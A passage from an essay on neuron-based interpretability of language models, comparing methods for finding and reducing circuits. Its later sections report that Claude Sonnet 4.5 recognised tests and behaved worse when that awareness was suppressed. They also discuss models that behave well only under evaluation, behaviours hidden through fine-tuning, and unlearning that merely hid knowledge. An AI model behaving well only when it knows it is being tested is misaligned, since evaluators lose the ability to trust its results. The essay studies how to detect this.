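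The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could count those as separate jobs. Some of its jobs seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures grow by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

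Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The essay uses this result to dispute the superposition hypothesis's prediction that a smaller network should pack unrelated concepts together. If language models behave the same way, shrinking one would blur the distinctions between its concepts, but its neurons would mix neither more nor fewer unrelated concepts.

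In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a model with a better architecture and the same size and training data. Older evidence against interpreting individual neurons may therefore have little bearing on current models. For example, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained the image classifier AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most.

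### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested the idea on one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. For each token, the paper kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which would raise a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06.

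Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. The simulation was the harder test, since random text is an easy comparison. Both tests worked best on strong activations, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

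*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the fourth Gospel's author and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so its inputs look unrelated but its contribution is the same. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

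A neuron can represent four concepts across a whole body of text but only one of them on the prompts for a particular task. A circuit that includes the neuron then has a clear interpretation on those prompts, although ablating the neuron would still damage its other functions elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. A circuit can therefore be large even when its neurons are easy to interpret.

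### Larger models need more neurons

The count of 320 neurons comes from one model and excludes its shared expert, which every token also passes through and which Tigges and colleagues did not reduce. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

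The same study applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

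| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts cover everything the model does to predict a token, so they don't give the size of a circuit for one behaviour. They also don't show whether each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately. They do make a complete explanation of a large model look harder, because even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone would still have to explain how 286,000 of them combine to predict one token.

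The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only a narrow range of tokens, its neurons will respond to few kinds of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

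### A reduction under another name

Keeping only the strongest neurons is also a form of capacity reduction, controlled by the number of neurons kept. It has the advantages of leaving the weights unchanged and requiring no training. But the selection changes with every token, so although the model uses only a small share of its neurons at a time, it may still use nearly all of them over a long text.

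A model can stop performing a rare behaviour with only a small rise in average loss. Suppose the target behaviour affects one token in 1,000, and removing the weak activations raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 7. The average loss rises by only 0.005. A model with a loss of 2 could have eleven such failures and stay within the 2.9% limit. Tigges and colleagues describe a way of restoring reasoning after the ablation, which suggests that some abilities were damaged more than the average loss shows.

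Descriptions of neurons need controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues used random directions in the model's activations as one baseline. A description should also be more useful than reading the prompt, a test that testingthewaters (2026) suggests in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

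That post argues that the choice of text largely determines how interpretable a model appears. Familiar text produces familiar activations, while safety researchers worry most about unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. One test of the last kind would invent a random environment with hidden states, give the model a series of observations from it, and ask for the next one. The environment would be new, so it could not have appeared in the ordinary text on which the descriptions were based. The post reports no such experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence for clean neurons but doesn't show that they fail.

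### Useful results or full understanding

Researchers can also study an intact model without explaining all of it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a practical goal, finding a measurable task that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first.

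Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Its researchers took the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had not isolated a circuit and had only a rough idea of the mechanism, but they learned that the original result was misleading.

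A reduced model would have been a poor substitute because the question was how this particular model behaved, and recognising a test may depend on abilities that appear only in capable models. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to replace the most capable ones, and the high cost of weight-sparse training supports their view.

One group of researchers working on sparse autoencoders spent months measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would make them useful. They learned more from practical tests. Measuring progress by circuit size has the same weakness, since reducing a circuit from 200 connections to 20 is progress only if the smaller circuit helps a researcher predict or change something.

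Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why a model took a particular harmful action, and the evidence for that is inside the model that acted.

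*The pragmatic interpretability trap* takes the opposing view, that practical success can crowd out understanding. It argues that researchers who study a model's internals then have to compete with methods that ignore those internals, on measures that favour such methods. Work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. For instance, subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 worked, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test, so nobody can be sure the same method will work on its successor.

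Leo Gao's essay on ambitious interpretability favours understanding a simpler model completely. Small models allow checks that are impossible in large ones, such as testing every subset of a circuit. They can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, for example, revealed one with long lists.

Nanda and colleagues don't rule out ambitious work, and they accept a correct prediction from a proposed mechanism as a measure of progress. The bracket experiment would pass that test. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to pursue understanding before it has to be useful. They give exploratory projects about two weeks before looking for a practical test, whereas fully explaining a model might take years and have no obvious application along the way.

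### Matching the reduction to the claim

A researcher looking for one circuit can decide how much reduction is acceptable based on what they want to claim, without settling that disagreement.

A researcher who claims only that some network can do a task in a certain way can use any reduction, including training a new model from scratch, as long as the circuit is faithful to the model that contains it. The Clock and Pizza networks are evidence that a transformer can add numbers on a circle, whether or not large language models do. Even a circuit pruned from random weights would show that the mechanism is possible. To claim that training tends to produce the mechanism, a researcher would need to find it in several separately trained networks.

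A claim about how this particular model does the task leaves much less freedom to change the model. The researcher can still reduce it a long way to find a candidate mechanism, but then needs to test each important step in the intact model. If the reduced circuit copies a name from one position to another, changing the corresponding signal in the intact model should change the answer as predicted. Methods that keep the original weights make it easier to match parts of the reduced circuit to parts of the intact model. After heavy retraining, the two models may share a general algorithm but use different heads, in which case the claim should cover only the algorithm.

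If the goal is to predict what this model will do on new inputs, the final evidence must come from a version with almost nothing removed. A reduced model is most likely to behave differently from the original on unusual inputs, as the pruned classifiers of Hooker and colleagues did on difficult images. Researchers can use a reduced model to choose which inputs to test, but they have to run the tests on the intact model.

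Such predictions don't always require a circuit. If the intact model behaves correctly on 3,000 independent prompts, a researcher can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. The calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. An explanation of the mechanism is most valuable for those, because it can indicate which changes to the prompt should matter.

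### Comparing the methods

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they change the model. "Held fixed" means what each method preserves from the intact model by design. All the methods still require a circuit search and its controls.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Held fixed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the intact model | From a few passes per prompt to about an hour for GPT-2 small | Weights, activations and usually gradients | The whole model | The circuit includes parts that serve other behaviours |
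| Keep only the strongest neurons | Ordinary forward passes | Weights and activations | All the weights | Average loss hides damage to rare behaviours |
| Compare a model before and after fine-tuning | Low if both versions exist | Weights of both versions | Both versions | The change only triggers an older mechanism |
| Use an earlier checkpoint | No training, but a new search for each checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | Architecture and training run | Components change roles later in training |
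| Low-rank truncation | One decomposition per matrix | Weights | The strongest directions in each matrix | Weak but important directions disappear |
| Curvature-based deletion | Passes over ordinary text, then one calculation per matrix | Weights, gradients and text | The directions that matter most on average | Arithmetic and rare facts disappear with memorised text |
| Tempering | Many sampling steps, repeated in several chains | Weights, gradients and text | Architecture and approximate position of the weights | The sampler adds plain damage |
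| Condense one circuit | Median of about 3 hours on one A100 per behaviour | Weights, gradients and task prompts | Original weights beneath a trained adapter | The adapter changes how the behaviour works |
| Retrain with sparse attention | 7 days for GPT-2 small and 14 for OLMo-7B, on one H100 | Weights and training text | Overall loss, within a limit | Training reorganises the heads |
| Study a separate small model | Low if a suitable one exists | The small model's weights | The task, and sometimes the training data | It uses a different algorithm |
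| Train a weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model | Training text and a full training run | Nothing, unless bridges link the two models | The circuit describes only the new model |

It makes sense to search the intact model first, because the search takes little compute and provides a baseline for every later reduction. If it finds a small circuit that passes the controls, no reduction is needed. Reduction becomes worthwhile when the circuit is too large to understand, when ablating it causes a lot of off-target damage, or when repeated searches keep finding different circuits. A method that leaves the weights alone or only deletes from them is then a better next step than retraining, because it has fewer ways to create something new.

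### A grammar circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama 3.1 8B chooses "are" after "The parents" but "is" after "The parent". The question is about how this particular model does a task, its weights are public, and suitable prompts are easy to write.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a search for this circuit in the intact model. It used four sentence patterns, including ones with a distracting phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, and gave every MLP neuron the score

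score = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, v(x′) is its activation on the altered one, and m is the logit difference between the two forms of the verb. The score has the same form as in edge attribution patching, but applies to single neurons. When calculating the gradient, the method treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the method it replaced.

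About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on new prompts. The model still preferred the right verb when the other MLP neurons were fixed at their averages, but this preference almost disappeared when the 200 were ablated instead. Circuits made from neuron activations were about a hundredth of the size of circuits made from the separate numbers that each MLP block writes to the residual stream.

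The researcher has little reason to reduce the model at this point, especially since condensation worked less well for verb agreement than for indirect objects. The researcher would do better to check the 200 neurons on longer sentences and ordinary prose, since the new prompts followed the same four patterns as the old ones. Neither score measures off-target damage, so that needs a separate test. The circuit includes only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry information from the noun to the verb also need an explanation.

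If ablating the neurons harmed the model's predictions on a lot of unrelated text, curvature-based deletion would be a reasonable way to start reducing its capacity. Agreement is a common pattern that should survive the deletion, and any mechanism found in the reduced model could be tested in the original. A researcher who only wanted an example of how a transformer can track singular and plural nouns could start with a small weight-sparse model.

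### A safety-relevant behaviour in a deployed model

If a developer suspects that a deployed model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the main experiments have to use that model, with its usual system prompt and tools, because the claim is about how it will behave in situations that differ from the tests.

A reduced model could mislead the developer. It may lose the ability to recognise tests and behave badly in all of them, or it may lose the ability to carry out the bad behaviour and look safe. The behaviour may also be rare and depend on a long conversation, so reduction could easily remove it with little effect on the average loss.

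The simplest experiment is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and measure how its behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether the change comes from the missing awareness or side effects of the intervention. Subtracting random directions of the same size would provide a baseline. The developer should also check that the model keeps its ordinary abilities and that the effect appears in several kinds of test.

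*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods could. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For detection, a trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice when labelled examples are plentiful, while neurons are more useful when labels are scarce.

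If the behaviour appeared after fine-tuning, the developer can compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through fine-tuning. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this.

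A reduced model can still help generate ideas. It might show, for example, that the model recognises tests partly by their neat formatting, and the developer could then vary the formatting of the tests given to the deployed model. An outside researcher without the weights could study an open model for the same purpose, but would have to test the resulting predictions through the deployed model's ordinary interface. Finding no such mechanism in the reduced or open model would be no reason to consider the deployed model safe.
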